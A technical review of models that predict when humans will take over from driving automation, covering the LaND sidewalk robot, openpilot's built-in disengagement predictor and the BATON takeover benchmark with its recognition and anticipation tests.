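The BMW predictors estimate how likely a disengagement is, but not how that likelihood would change if the car turned left, for example. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) describes a predictor that can compare such options for a small sidewalk robot. Its input includes a sequence of actions the robot could take next. The robot drives by searching for the sequence with the lowest predicted risk, so the predictor also serves as its driving policy.

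### Six hours on sidewalks

The robot is a Clearpath Jackal, which is half a metre long and weighs 17 kilograms. *BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used the same model of robot for an earlier navigation system. For LaND, the robot had one wide-angle front camera, and its only action was a change of heading. A person followed with a remote control and switched off the automation when the robot hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do so. The person then steered it back onto the sidewalk and switched the automation on again.

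The log covers 17.4 kilometres in 6 hours, a slow walking pace. It has 34,800 entries, one every half metre, and records 1,926 disengagements, or one every 9 metres. Nuro's test vehicles in California went more than 100,000 times as far between disengagements. The robot disengaged so often partly because the team also let weaker policies drive it while collecting data, which gave them plenty of examples in a few hours.

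The robot learns what counts as good driving only from the person's interventions, with no programmed rule against driveways. It can therefore learn any preference that the person applies consistently and that is visible in the camera image.

### Predicting the result of an action sequence

Let o(t) be the current image, a(t), a(t+1) and so on the next actions, and d(t+h) = 1 if the robot is disengaged h steps from now. For every step up to a horizon of H steps, the network estimates

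P( d(t+h) = 1 | o(t), a(t), a(t+1), …, a(t+h) ).

A predictor that receives only the scene estimates P( d(t+h) = 1 | o(t) ) instead.

A MobileNetV2, one of the image networks that Kuhn later tried, processes the camera image, and its output sets the starting memory of an LSTM. The LSTM then processes the candidate actions one at a time and outputs the probability of disengagement after each. Because a single network combines the image and the actions, as in early fusion, it can learn that a left turn is dangerous only if there is a wall on the left.

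One of two changes Kahn and colleagues made to the usual training procedure was to fill half of every batch with sequences that end in a disengagement, so that the network trains on enough of them. This makes the predicted probabilities too high for ordinary driving, but it should matter little for ranking actions.

The other change fills in missing actions for images taken just before a disengagement. If the person intervenes after two steps, for example, the log has no automated actions for the rest of the horizon. The team drew the missing actions at random from the data set and labelled all of those steps as disengaged, assuming that no action can undo a disengagement. Without this padding, the most informative images would have lacked complete sequences for training.

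### How the robot chooses an action

The planner gives each candidate sequence a cost,

C = sum over h of [ d̂(t+h) + α · |a(t+h) − g|² ],

where d̂ is the predicted probability of disengagement, g is the desired heading at a junction and α is the importance of following it. The test routes had no junctions, so the team set α to zero and the cost was simply the sum of the probabilities. Since a disengaged robot stays disengaged in the training data, this sum estimates how many of the next H steps the robot would spend disengaged. An early disengagement therefore costs more than a late one.

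The search method is the one from BADGR, and it runs again at every time step:

1. Take the previous plan â and shift it forward by one step.
2. Draw 8,192 random variations of it. Action h of a variation is ã(h) = 0.5 · (â(h+1) + ε(h)) + 0.5 · ã(h−1), where ε(h) is random noise. The last term makes neighbouring actions similar, so the sequences are smooth turns and not jitter.
3. Run each sequence through the network with the current image and add up its cost.
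4. Average all the sequences, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−50 · C). The average is the new plan.
5. Carry out its first action, take a new image and start again.

Suppose a parked bicycle blocks the middle of the sidewalk, with a hedge on the left and the kerb on the right. This example uses invented numbers and only three candidates and four steps.

| Candidate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Cost |
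|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.62 |
| Left, along the hedge | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Right, along the kerb | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The left sequence's cost is 0.10 lower than the right one's, so its weight is e⁵, or about 148, times as large. The weight of driving straight is practically zero. If the two turns begin with 20-degree heading changes to the left and right, the weighted average is 19.7 degrees to the left.

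If left and right turns score equally, averaging them can send the robot straight into the bicycle. Starting from the previous plan makes this less likely, because once the robot has begun to turn left, most variations will be left turns. Kahn and colleagues found that the robot needed this planner, rather than a simpler random search, to drive successfully in real time on its small computer.

A car would also need a reward for making progress. The Jackal chose only its heading, but a car that also chose its speed could avoid nearly all disengagements by standing still.

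### Results on new sidewalks

The team trained three methods on the same log and tested them on 2.3 kilometres of sidewalk that were not in the training data. The test sidewalks had parked bicycles, dense foliage, sun glare and sharp turns. Behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning, trains a network to reproduce the recorded actions. The reinforcement learning method, which Kendall and colleagues had developed for a car, compresses the images and then learns to maximise a reward. In this test, the reward was −1 for each disengagement and 0 otherwise.

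| Method | Average distance until disengagement | Disengagements in 2.3 km (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| LaND | 87.5 m | about 26 |
| Behavioural cloning | 13.4 m | about 170 |
| Kendall and colleagues' method | 2.0 m | about 1,150 |

The gap between LaND and the other two methods is far too large to be luck. But a few long runs raise LaND's average, including one of more than 400 metres. Only a third of its runs exceeded 50 metres, though neither of the other methods reached that distance in any run.

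The result is weaker evidence against imitation learning in general, because behavioural cloning normally copies a competent human. Here it copied whatever was driving the robot when the log was made, excluding data within 2 metres of a disengagement. Those drivers had failed every 9 metres on average, so 13.4 metres is roughly what a good copy of them should achieve. LaND could do much better than its training data because it also learned from the failures which actions to avoid. The LaND paper suggests combining the method with expert demonstrations.

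The reinforcement learning comparison also puts Kendall's method at a disadvantage. The method was designed to learn from data collected by its current policy, but here it had to learn from a fixed log. The team had no access to the original code and assembled a version from existing components.

In another test, LaND drove 1.3 kilometres of new sidewalk, trained on the resulting data and drove the same route again. The average distance between disengagements rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, which means about 13 disengagements before retraining and 6 after. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in six. The network may also have memorised parts of the route.

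Kahn and colleagues evaluated the model by how well the robot drove and did not report an AUC. Their figures show candidate paths coloured by the predicted probability of disengagement, which is high for paths that lead into obstacles, streets and driveways.

### A hard place or a bad action

A scene-only predictor is closely related to LaND's. If π(a | o) is the probability that the policy in the log chose action sequence a after image o, then

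P(d | o) = sum over a of π(a | o) · P(d | o, a).

The scene-only probability is an average over the old policy's actions, weighted by how often it took each one. Suppose that policy drove straight 70 percent of the time, left 20 percent and right 10 percent. The table gives the risk at step 4 for the bicycle and for an invented gap between two building-site fences.

| Scene | Straight | Left | Right | Scene only |
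|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked bicycle | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Gap between fences | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

A scene-only predictor assigns almost the same risk to the two places. The separate columns show that the gap is hard whatever the robot does, while the bicycle is a problem only if the robot drives straight at it. If a software update made the robot pass bicycles on the left 95 percent of the time and drive straight on otherwise, the scene-only risk at the bicycle would fall to 0.10, and the old predictor's estimate would be far too high. The risk of each action would not change, as long as the person with the remote control kept to the same standards for intervening.

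The log may not contain the examples needed to fill in those columns. If the old policy always drove straight at bicycles, no entry shows what happens when the robot turns left instead, and the network's prediction must rely on left turns in other scenes. The planner makes such predictions more dangerous because it compares thousands of sequences and favours those with the lowest predicted cost, which are often ones whose risk the network has underestimated.

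LaND corrects these mistakes by acting on them and training on the results. If the network wrongly rates a left turn as safe, the robot turns left, the person intervenes, and the next round of training includes the failure. At walking pace, such mistakes do little harm. For BADGR, the team went further and had the robot drive at random, with collisions allowed, to cover more actions. The random commands varied smoothly because independent ones would mostly have cancelled out and sent the robot straight ahead. Neither approach is acceptable for a car in traffic.

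Car logs can also mislead a predictor when the car's policy uses inputs the predictor lacks, such as radar or a map. LaND largely avoids this problem because the robot's policies chose their actions from the same camera images that the predictor received. A car, however, may brake hard only when its radar detects something the camera misses. If the safety driver often takes over at those moments, a camera-based predictor could learn that braking causes disengagements.

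More recent work on driving adds the missing actions artificially. *BranchDrive* (2026) provides 1,751 sets of thirteen different actions, with all the actions in a set starting from the same situation. Models that received both the scene's history and the action predicted the outcomes best overall, but one of the strongest predicted differences between actions that were typically only about 65 percent as large as the real ones. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) reports that a planner's own proposals are too similar for a second network to learn to choose well among them. It therefore shifts the recorded human path sideways towards the edge of the road, or forwards towards the vehicle ahead, and adds the shifted paths to the training data.

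### Warnings that take the next action into account

An action-conditioned predictor can also be used only to warn of failures. In *Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion*, Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues (2022) let a field robot's existing controller drive and predicted failures from the controller's planned motion and the current sensor data. They report that their method identified failures better than earlier methods.

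It is less clear how much the action adds to such a warning. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) compared a failure detector that receives only the current images with a predictor that also receives the robot's next actions. They tested both on simulated tasks with a robot arm and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without a false alarm. For one policy, the detector scored 74.4 percent and the predictor 76.4 percent. For another, they scored 83.8 and 83.1 percent. Raising an alarm when either of them did gave 77.0 percent for the first policy and 86.5 percent for the second, with earlier warnings.

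The small difference makes sense if each policy nearly always takes the same action in the same situation. The image then largely determines the action, so adding the action to the input provides little new information. Conditioning on actions should matter much more when the system has to choose between alternatives, as LaND does.

LaND also needs a person to watch the robot constantly, which the LaND paper calls tedious and costly. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023), a robot requests supervision only when its error predictor detects a likely failure or an unfamiliar situation, and any intervention that follows becomes new training data. However, a failure the predictor misses may happen with nobody watching, and so produce no intervention label.

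### Takeovers of real cars

Tesla appears to have applied the idea to cars by 2022. CleanTechnica's *Similarities Between Tesla FSD And Cruise, Argo AI, & Waymo* relays a software engineer's summary of a company presentation that year. According to the summary, Tesla's software generates many candidate paths and scores them in several ways. One method uses a network trained on interventions to estimate whether the human would take over. The article gives no accuracy figures.

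Much of the published research uses simulated takeovers. In *TakeAD* (2025), a rule-based program plays the human who takes over, and *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) also reports only simulated experiments. The clearest exception is *Improving While Deployed*, which uses 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. It trains a network to score candidate trajectories in a given scene.

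They first had to decide what a takeover reveals about a plan. Their driving model produces a new six-second plan ten times a second, so the car carries out only the first tenth of a second of each. If the driver takes over four seconds later, about 40 newer plans have replaced the original one, and nobody can tell how it would have ended. The team therefore gave a negative label only to the path that the car really drove in the six seconds containing the takeover. If s is that path's score and s̄ is a kind of average score of the alternatives, training minimises

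log(1 + exp(s − s̄)),

which lowers the driven path's score relative to the others without labelling any one of them as good.

This label is rather blunt, because the whole six-second path counts as negative even if the driver takes over after one second and drives the other five. The stated reason is that the correction often came too late. The candidates therefore include the same human manoeuvre shifted 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, along with the model's 32 plans and random variations of them. Some of the shifted paths leave the road, and the scorer has to reject those.

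The team used the scorer to revise the planner's training data, not to drive as LaND does. They replaced about a third of the training targets from the six seconds before takeovers with higher-scoring paths, then retrained the planner. In 587 simulated scenes reconstructed from other real takeovers, this raised the success rate from 70.9 to 81.6 percent, while imitating the recorded paths directly raised it to 75.3 percent. The other road users in these scenes followed their recorded paths and could not react to the car.

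The planner reached only 77.3 percent when trained to maximise the score directly, which is closer to LaND's approach. The authors suggest that its new trajectories became less like those the scorer had learned from, which made the scores less reliable. They tested the scorer itself only on expert driving without takeovers, where its chosen path was on average 1.56 metres from the human's over six seconds, compared with 5.00 metres for a random choice. That test doesn't measure whether a low score predicts a takeover.

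## The disengagement predictor inside openpilot

Openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver assistance software, includes a disengagement predictor that runs in privately owned cars, whereas Kuhn ran BMW's predictor only on recordings. While openpilot steers, its driving network also estimates how likely the driver is to intervene in the next few seconds. Hecker and Kuhn instead trained a separate network to make this prediction.

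Users mount a comma.ai device on the windshield and connect it to the car's internal data network, which carries openpilot's steering, accelerator and brake commands. The software supports more than 300 car models. Like Tesla's Autopilot, it is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road at all times. comma.ai's release post *openpilot 0.10* (2025) reports 20,000 users.

### Brake, accelerator and steering

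The driving model has separate outputs for interventions with the brake, the accelerator and the steering wheel. It gives probabilities for five time horizons, including four seconds, and writes them to the car's log 20 times a second.

Separate outputs are more informative than Kuhn's single failure probability. A likely brake press suggests that the car is going faster than the driver wants, and a likely accelerator press suggests that it is going slower. A display or a planner could respond differently to each.

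But of the three interventions, only braking always returns control to the driver. Pressing the accelerator also used to switch openpilot off, until comma.ai made this a setting, so it can now cause a disengagement in one car but not in another. A driver can also turn the wheel to help openpilot through a bend without switching it off, which comma.ai calls a steering override. If the steering output includes these overrides, it predicts more than disengagements.

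### Labels from users' drives

According to the *openpilot Documentation*, openpilot uploads users' drives to comma.ai's servers by default, and the company trains its models on them. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a public data set of drives with comma.ai devices, contains 1,793 takeovers in about 89 hours of assisted driving, or 20 an hour. If the whole fleet is similar and each user drives with assistance for half an hour a day, comma.ai could collect 200,000 takeovers a day, whereas Kuhn had 2,549 from six months.

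The release post *openpilot 0.9.0* (2022) explains how comma.ai used logged interventions as labels for a different model, which monitors the driver through a cabin camera. To avoid the expense of labelling large data sets by hand, the company trained the model to predict whether the driver would disengage, override or otherwise interact with the car within a set number of seconds. It treated a high probability as a sign that the driver was ready to take over. Recordings from parked cars, in which drivers presumably pay less attention, served as examples of unready drivers.

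The labels worked well for subtle distractions but failed for some relaxed drivers. A driver on an open highway may watch the road for a long time without touching anything. The model misclassified some of these drivers as distracted, particularly if they tilted their heads. comma.ai labelled a handful of the doubtful images by hand, trained a helper model to separate relaxed drivers from distracted ones, and used that model to regenerate the labels. The released model detected 15 percent more distractions with no extra false positives.

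A predictor of openpilot's own disengagements has a similar problem, because ten minutes without an intervention are labeled 0 whether openpilot drove well or the road was easy. *openpilot 0.9.0* doesn't describe how comma.ai builds the labels for the driving model's disengagement outputs, or whether it filters out routine interventions.

### Sharing a network with the driving policy

The driving model learns to imitate human drivers from the fleet's recordings. comma.ai gives it no explicit information about traffic lights or stop signs, but it has learned to obey them. The disengagement outputs belong to the same network, so they can use the information it already extracts from the video for steering and speed, with little extra computation.

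Sharing a network may also limit the disengagement outputs. In version 0.9.0, comma.ai added random noise to the network's internal features during training, which restricted them to about 700 bits per video frame. This bottleneck makes the model less likely to rely on shortcuts, such as flaws in simulated images that give away the right answer. *openpilot 0.9.0* says that all the steering and speed outputs share the bottleneck but doesn't mention the disengagement outputs. If they share it too, information that helps to predict the driver but not to steer the car has to fit into the same 700 bits as the information used for driving.

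The simulator uses estimated depth to redraw each recorded scene from positions the car never occupied, so that the model can learn to correct its own deviations. If a driver braked behind a stopped bus and the simulator moves the car a metre to the left, we can't tell from the log whether the driver would have braked in the new position. It is unclear from the post whether comma.ai trains the disengagement outputs on these shifted views or only on the original ones.

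Any new driving model also has to learn to predict disengagements from drives with earlier models, because nobody has driven with it yet. Those records can be out of date when the policy changes. Version 0.9.0, for example, replaced a component that had made the model slow to react to sudden events. Drivers who used to brake because of that delay may no longer need to, but their old brake presses could remain in the training data. Hecker and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling the errors of the same network they wanted to monitor.

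### Confidence displays and cautious acceleration

comma.ai's comma four device, launched in 2025, shows the driver a coloured ball that rises and turns green as openpilot's confidence in its understanding of the scene increases. Disengagement probabilities would be a natural basis for this display, but comma.ai describes the ball only in terms of confidence. An arc on the same screen grows when openpilot approaches its steering limits, a warning that doesn't require predicting what the driver will do.

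Few drivers would tolerate as many false alarms as Kuhn's system would give, but they may accept a gradual display in which a ball sinks a little in the same places. The accuracy of the prediction doesn't show whether drivers look at the ball or take over sooner when it sinks.

openpilot also acts on a related prediction. Its driving model estimates when a human would press the accelerator or the brake, and a feature called Gas Gating uses these estimates to hold back acceleration before a traffic light or a motorway exit. These are predictions of pedal use, not of disengagements, so ordinary manual driving can provide examples too.

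Once the software acts on a prediction, it changes the logs used to train the next model. If openpilot coasts towards red lights instead of accelerating, drivers have less reason to brake early, and the next model may learn that red lights seldom lead to an early intervention. This would be correct only for cars with the new feature.

### From three probabilities to one

A single confidence value requires some way of combining the three interventions. One option is to assume that they are independent once the scene is given. If b, g and s are the probabilities of a brake, accelerator and steering intervention within the same horizon, the probability of at least one is

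p = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − g)(1 − s).

Suppose openpilot follows a lorry towards a narrow bend, with invented values b = 0.06, g = 0.02 and s = 0.10. The probability of no intervention is 0.94 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.83, so p is about 0.17.

The independence assumption rarely holds exactly. A driver who swerves around a stopped car often brakes as well, and such overlap makes the true combined probability lower than the calculated one. The combined probability could range from 0.10, the largest of the three, if the interventions overlapped completely, to 0.18, their sum, if no two occurred together. Both values are well below the warning threshold of 0.5, so the assumption makes little difference to whether this driver gets a warning.

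It can change how a predictor ranks the windows, and AUPRC depends only on that ranking. Here are two more invented cases.

| Scene | Brake | Accelerator | Steering | Combined, if independent | Combined, if fully overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy roundabout | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Queue ahead | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The roundabout ranks higher under independence, and the queue ranks higher under complete overlap.

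### A test on five drives

Wang and colleagues compared openpilot's predictor with their own models. They could recover its logged probabilities for 26 of their drives, five of which belonged to the test set. These five drives contain 1,458 windows and 30 takeovers. A takeover followed 178 of the windows within three seconds, a base rate of 0.122.

openpilot calculated the logged values during the drive, so the model cannot have trained on the outcomes. This is an important advantage over most of the results so far.

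For each five-second window, the team took the highest combined probability at the four-second horizon. They don't state the formula for combining the interventions. The competing model uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs are simple statistics of the car's signals over the window, such as the mean, maximum and slope.

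| Predictor | AUPRC by window | AUPRC by takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.122 | not reported |
| openpilot's built-in predictor | 0.293 | 0.101 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.771 | 0.732 |

The second column counts each takeover once, using its highest-scoring window, and compares it with separate three-second stretches of ordinary driving. The 0.101 is hard to judge without the score that guessing would get. By window, openpilot's score is 2.4 times the base rate, so its probabilities contain some information about upcoming takeovers.

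Wang and colleagues conclude that a production system's own predictor leaves most of the task unsolved. That fairly describes the 0.293, but the gap between the two models is little evidence of which is better at predicting takeovers before they begin. The trees receive the driver's pedal and steering inputs, including the torque on the wheel, so they can detect a takeover already in progress. openpilot's driving model works mainly from video of the road, which shows a brake press only once the car slows down. In the full benchmark, the trees fell almost to the base rate when the team removed these signals and ended the windows before the driver's first input.

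The trees were also trained on BATON's definition of a takeover, while openpilot's outputs follow comma.ai's definition. In 96 percent of the data set's transitions between human and assisted driving, openpilot steered and the car's original cruise control managed the speed. A driver who braked because that cruise control came too close to a lorry was correcting another company's software. openpilot's model could still learn to predict the brake press, but it wasn't predicting a failure of openpilot's own plan.

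The scoring may have put openpilot at a further disadvantage, because each window's score is its highest probability. Suppose the four-second probability jumps to 0.6 as the car passes a cyclist and drops once the cyclist is behind. A window that ends 4.5 seconds after the peak still scores 0.6, although the period covered by that prediction is over. Using the last value in each window would have avoided this. The mismatch between openpilot's four-second horizon and the three-second label probably matters less, because the benchmark leaves out negative windows with a takeover up to two seconds beyond the three-second horizon.

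Five drives is also a very small sample. The 178 positive windows overlap heavily, with about six per takeover, so they are more like 30 independent observations. One driver with unusual habits could change the result considerably. The choice of drives also matters, since the trees scored 0.771 on these five but only about 0.48 on the full test set of 76, with nearly the same base rate. The BATON recordings come from many versions of openpilot, from 0.7 to 0.11, so the 0.293 may combine results from several driving models.

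A fairer comparison would withhold the driver's inputs from the trees and use only windows that end before the driver acts. Wang and colleagues tried this, but it left nine positive windows from three takeovers, and neither openpilot's predictor nor the trees could be distinguished from chance. The paper does not report whether adding openpilot's probabilities to the trees' inputs improves the score. That test would show whether the probabilities contain information that the car's signals don't.

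### Other manufacturers

Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* combines five measures of a person's driving into a value from 0 to 100 that reflects the likelihood of a future collision. It rates the human driver and does not estimate when Tesla's software will need help. The network trained on interventions in CleanTechnica's article is closer to openpilot's predictor, but it came without accuracy figures. Neither document includes a figure comparable to openpilot's 0.293, and it is unclear whether other manufacturers disclosed one in 2025 or 2026.

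## BATON: recognising a takeover and anticipating one

The decision trees that outscored openpilot's built-in predictor had access to the driver's pedal and steering inputs. Without those inputs, they did little better than chance. BATON, the data set behind that comparison, therefore has one test for recognising a takeover and another for anticipating it.

### Volunteers' cars and a broad label

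BATON has grown to 204.9 hours of driving by 173 people, from 136.6 hours by 127 drivers in an earlier version. A fixed benchmark uses 162.1 of the current hours and covers 150 drivers, 565 drives and 1,793 takeovers. Each recording combines a road camera, a cabin camera, the car's own signals, the radar distance to the vehicle ahead and map features such as the type of road. In reply to jacky028's *Request for full BATON dataset access*, one of the authors said the team was enlarging the data set and improving its labels and tests after feedback on the paper.

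The drivers are ordinary owners who volunteered recordings from their own cars, not trained safety drivers. They switch the assistance off for ordinary manoeuvres, such as turning into a side street, as well as to avoid a crash. Five drivers account for 31 percent of the benchmark hours, while 80 contributed less than half an hour each. Nearly all the takeovers come from drives that combined openpilot's steering with the car's own cruise control.

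BATON defines a takeover broadly. A car counts as assisted while either steering assistance or cruise control is active, and a takeover occurs when neither is active any longer. This includes cases where the car had only been holding its speed. Before filtering, the logs contain 1,003 switch-offs of steering assistance alone, 977 of cruise control alone and 244 of both at the same moment. The last number is surprisingly low, given that both systems were active for 70 percent of the assisted time. Perhaps one often switches off a fraction of a second before the other, and the log then lists only the later switch-off.

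BATON classifies a takeover as driver-initiated if there was pedal or steering input in the three seconds before the switch-off, and as system-initiated otherwise. By this rule, drivers initiated 92.5 percent of takeovers. The true share could be higher, because a driver can also press the cancel button without touching the pedals or turning the wheel.

### Which windows each test allows

In both tests, a model receives a five-second window of data and estimates whether a takeover will follow within three seconds. Windows end half a second apart, so each takeover normally has six positive windows. The input always excludes four signals produced by the automation, including the two on/off flags that define the label. The team trained the models on data from 104 drivers, tuned them on another 26 and tested them on the remaining 20.

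The recognition test includes the driver's inputs. The anticipation test removes six measurements of braking, acceleration and steering force, and keeps a positive window only if it ends at least one second before the driver's first input. The second rule is necessary because the car's speed and steering angle remain available, so a model could infer that the driver had braked from the car's deceleration.

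In an invented example of a takeover, openpilot steers towards a parked van that sticks out into the lane. At second 19.4, the driver starts to pull the wheel left, but openpilot stays on. At second 20.0, the driver also brakes, and openpilot switches off.

| Window (seconds) | Time left until switch-off | Position relative to the driver's first input | Recognition test | Anticipation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
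| 12.0 to 17.0 | 3.0 s | ends 2.4 s before | positive | positive |
| 12.5 to 17.5 | 2.5 s | ends 1.9 s before | positive | positive |
| 13.0 to 18.0 | 2.0 s | ends 1.4 s before | positive | positive |
| 13.5 to 18.5 | 1.5 s | ends 0.9 s before | positive | dropped |
| 14.0 to 19.0 | 1.0 s | ends 0.4 s before | positive | dropped |
| 14.5 to 19.5 | 0.5 s | contains 0.1 s of steering | positive | dropped |

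Only the last window contains any of the driver's action. The trees use summary values of each signal, such as its maximum and its last reading, so even a tenth of a second of force on the wheel can reveal the takeover.

A model can fairly use a brake press to recognise a takeover, but presenting its recognition score as foresight would be misleading. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) defines data leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from the way researchers collect, sample or process the data. It lists 329 papers in 17 fields with errors of this and similar kinds. The link between a brake press and a takeover is not spurious, and a car can read its own pedals. The BATON team points out that early recognition could help a car transfer control more smoothly, but a warning has little value to drivers who are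 already braking.

### From 0.478 to 0.056

The same type of tree model took both tests. The last row gives the best result of all the team's attempts at anticipation.

| Test | Base rate | AUPRC by window | Multiple of the base rate | AUPRC by takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, trees | 0.120 | 0.478 | 4.0 | 0.385 |
| Anticipation, trees | 0.035 | 0.056 | 1.6 | 0.026 |
| Anticipation, best attempt | 0.035 | 0.070 | 2.0 | 0.040 |

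Some of the fall occurs because the anticipation test has fewer positive windows. Suppose a model catches 30 percent of the positive windows in the recognition test with a precision of 80 percent. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would be 52 percent at the anticipation test's base rate of 0.035. That drop is much smaller than the fall to 0.056. The team concludes that nearly all of the recognition performance comes from observing the driver's action.

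The two tests also cover different takeovers, which makes their results harder to compare. If the driver's first input comes early enough, no positive window can end at least one second before it, and the takeover is excluded from the anticipation test. This excluded 125 of the 217 takeovers in the test set, leaving 92. Shortening the margin from one second to half a second restored only four, so in the other 121 some input signal must already have been active more than two seconds before the switch-off.

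That is a long time for a takeover to be under way. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, analysed 6,206 takeovers from a larger collection, ADAS-TO, also recorded with openpilot's software. Drivers often braked or steered before the assistance switched off, but the median gap was only 0.08 seconds. Wang and Zhou defined an input more strictly, ignoring the accelerator and counting steering only while the wheel turned faster than 2 degrees per second. Many of the early inputs in BATON may therefore come from a hand resting on the wheel, a small correction in a bend or a foot on the accelerator.

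If so, the recognition model partly detects drivers who have begun to help the car some time before they switch off the automation. This would also help explain why, according to the abstract of BATON's earlier version, takeovers develop more gradually than the opposite transition and benefit from a longer prediction horizon. The gradual change may be in the driver's involvement rather than in anything on the road.

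It also means the anticipation test contains mostly takeovers in which the driver acted late, which could be the more abrupt ones. Scoring the recognition model on the same 92 takeovers would show how much of the sharp drop in performance comes from testing on different cases. A longer horizon would bring many of the other 125 takeovers back into the test.

### One false alarm per hour

Because AUPRC doesn't measure how often a driver would hear a false alarm, the team counted how many takeovers the model caught at a false-alarm rate fixed in advance. They divided ordinary assisted driving into three-second stretches and set the threshold so that one stretch per hour would raise an alarm.

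| False alarms per hour | Takeovers recognised (trees) | Takeovers anticipated (best model) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.7% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 28.1% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 29.5% | 2.2% |

One false alarm per hour is a demanding standard. An hour has 1,200 three-second stretches, so one false alarm is a false-positive rate of less than 0.1 percent. The rate for Kuhn's fused system was just under 15 percent. The test drives contain about 16 hours of assisted driving. At one false alarm per hour, the recognition model would raise about 16 false alarms and catch 61 takeovers, so roughly four in five of its alarms would be correct. The best anticipation model would catch two takeovers with the same number of false alarms. Both models would probably do slightly worse in a car, because the team set the thresholds using the same test drives.

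Most of the recognised takeovers triggered an alarm early. The trees caught 24.0 percent of all takeovers at least two seconds before the switch-off, which fits the idea that many drivers touch the controls well in advance. Doubling the permitted false alarms adds only 1.4 percentage points. The trees probably miss many of the rest because those drivers act at the last moment. If a driver brakes a tenth of a second before the assistance switches off, a window that ends half a second before the switch-off cannot contain the brake press.

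The model also recognises some switch-offs much better than others. The AUPRC by takeover was 0.72 when only the steering assistance ended and 0.05 when steering and cruise control ended together. The second kind is rare, which lowers its AUPRC. But recall, which does not depend on the base rate, also differed. At the same threshold, the model detected 79 percent of the first kind and only 30 percent of the second. The team considers the simultaneous switch-offs the most relevant to safety.

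### Attempts to raise the anticipation score

Five seconds may be too short, or the trees may be too simple. The team tried various other inputs and models on the anticipation test, where guessing scores 0.035.

| Model and input | AUPRC by window |
|---|---|
| Trees, 5 seconds of car signals | 0.056 |
| Trees, with the driver's posture | 0.070 |
| Trees, with features from a video model | 0.043 to 0.049 |
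| Trees, 30 or 60 seconds of signals | 0.064 and 0.068 |
| Neural network, 60 seconds of video only | 0.039 |
| Neural network, 60 seconds of video, posture and signals | 0.061 |
| The same network, trained with a teacher | 0.070 |

Software extracts the driver's posture from the cabin video by locating 17 points on the body twice a second. The teacher in the last row is a recognition model that receives the driver's inputs. The team trained the network to match the teacher's probabilities without those inputs, hoping it would learn which situations lead drivers to act. The network did no better than the trees with posture data.

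Video features did not help with takeovers, but the same kind of features helped with the opposite transition, in which a driver switches the assistance on. In BATON's test of that transition, they raised the AUPRC from 0.236 to 0.335, so they do capture something useful about the road.

The team repeated the anticipation test on the 26 drivers used for tuning, who supplied 160 suitable takeovers. The trees scored 0.075, or 0.102 with posture data, against a base rate of 0.039. The team takes this as further evidence of near-chance performance. That is slightly harsh, since the higher score is 2.6 times the base rate, though tuning on the same drives may have inflated it. On the test drivers, the trees scored 0.067 with a margin of half a second before the driver's first input and 0.030 with a margin of two seconds, so whatever weak signal exists seems to lie close to the driver's action.

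There are only 92 takeovers, from 20 people. Resampling them gives a 95 percent interval of 0.019 to 0.041 for the trees' AUPRC by takeover, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for recognition. The small sample therefore cannot explain the gap between the two tests. But it is too small to settle finer questions, such as whether the driver's posture helps at all, because the intervals with and without it overlap. The team estimates that a test set of 300 such takeovers would require a dataset of 500 to 550 hours.

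General-purpose vision-language models, which answer questions about images, did not do well either, although BATON reports their results only for recognition. Twelve models received three frames per camera from each window. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an AUPRC of 0.202 when it also received a text summary of the car's state, including the pedals. These models were not trained on takeovers, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so their results are weak evidence about what information the video contains.

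### Is the information missing?

The BATON team thinks anticipation failed because the recorded signals contain little information about a takeover before the driver acts. They expect better measurements of the driver, such as gaze or physiology, to help. Their main argument is that many methods failed at anticipation, while the same methods worked once the driver's inputs were restored. This is good evidence that a poor choice of model did not cause the failure, but weaker evidence that the information is missing, because the models could also have had too few examples, or too mixed a set of takeovers, to learn from.

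Wang and Zhou's results suggest that the signals contain some information, at least for one kind of takeover. They selected 1,887 episodes in which an assisted car began to close in on the vehicle ahead and the driver had not touched the controls for three seconds. In 308 of them, the assistance switched off within the next three seconds. A simple statistical model used the closing speed, the car's own speed and how fast the gap was shrinking relative to its size, but no driver inputs. For drivers not in its training data, it predicted a switch-off in the next quarter of a second with an AUC of 0.756.

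Wang and Zhou then added a comparison with human braking. They simulated how a typical driver would have responded over the previous second and measured how much faster the real car was closing in than the simulated one. This raised the AUC to 0.765. With alarms in about 5 percent of the episodes without a switch-off, the model caught 48 percent of the switch-offs, and 29 percent at least a second in advance.

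These figures are hard to compare with BATON's because AUC and AUPRC are different measures. One can be roughly converted to the other if the scores of positive and negative windows follow two bell curves of equal width. At BATON's base rate of 0.035, an AUPRC of 0.06 then corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64, and an AUC of 0.76 would correspond to an AUPRC of about 0.13. On that assumption, BATON's models are weak but better than chance, and the car-following model is more accurate than they are, though still not good.

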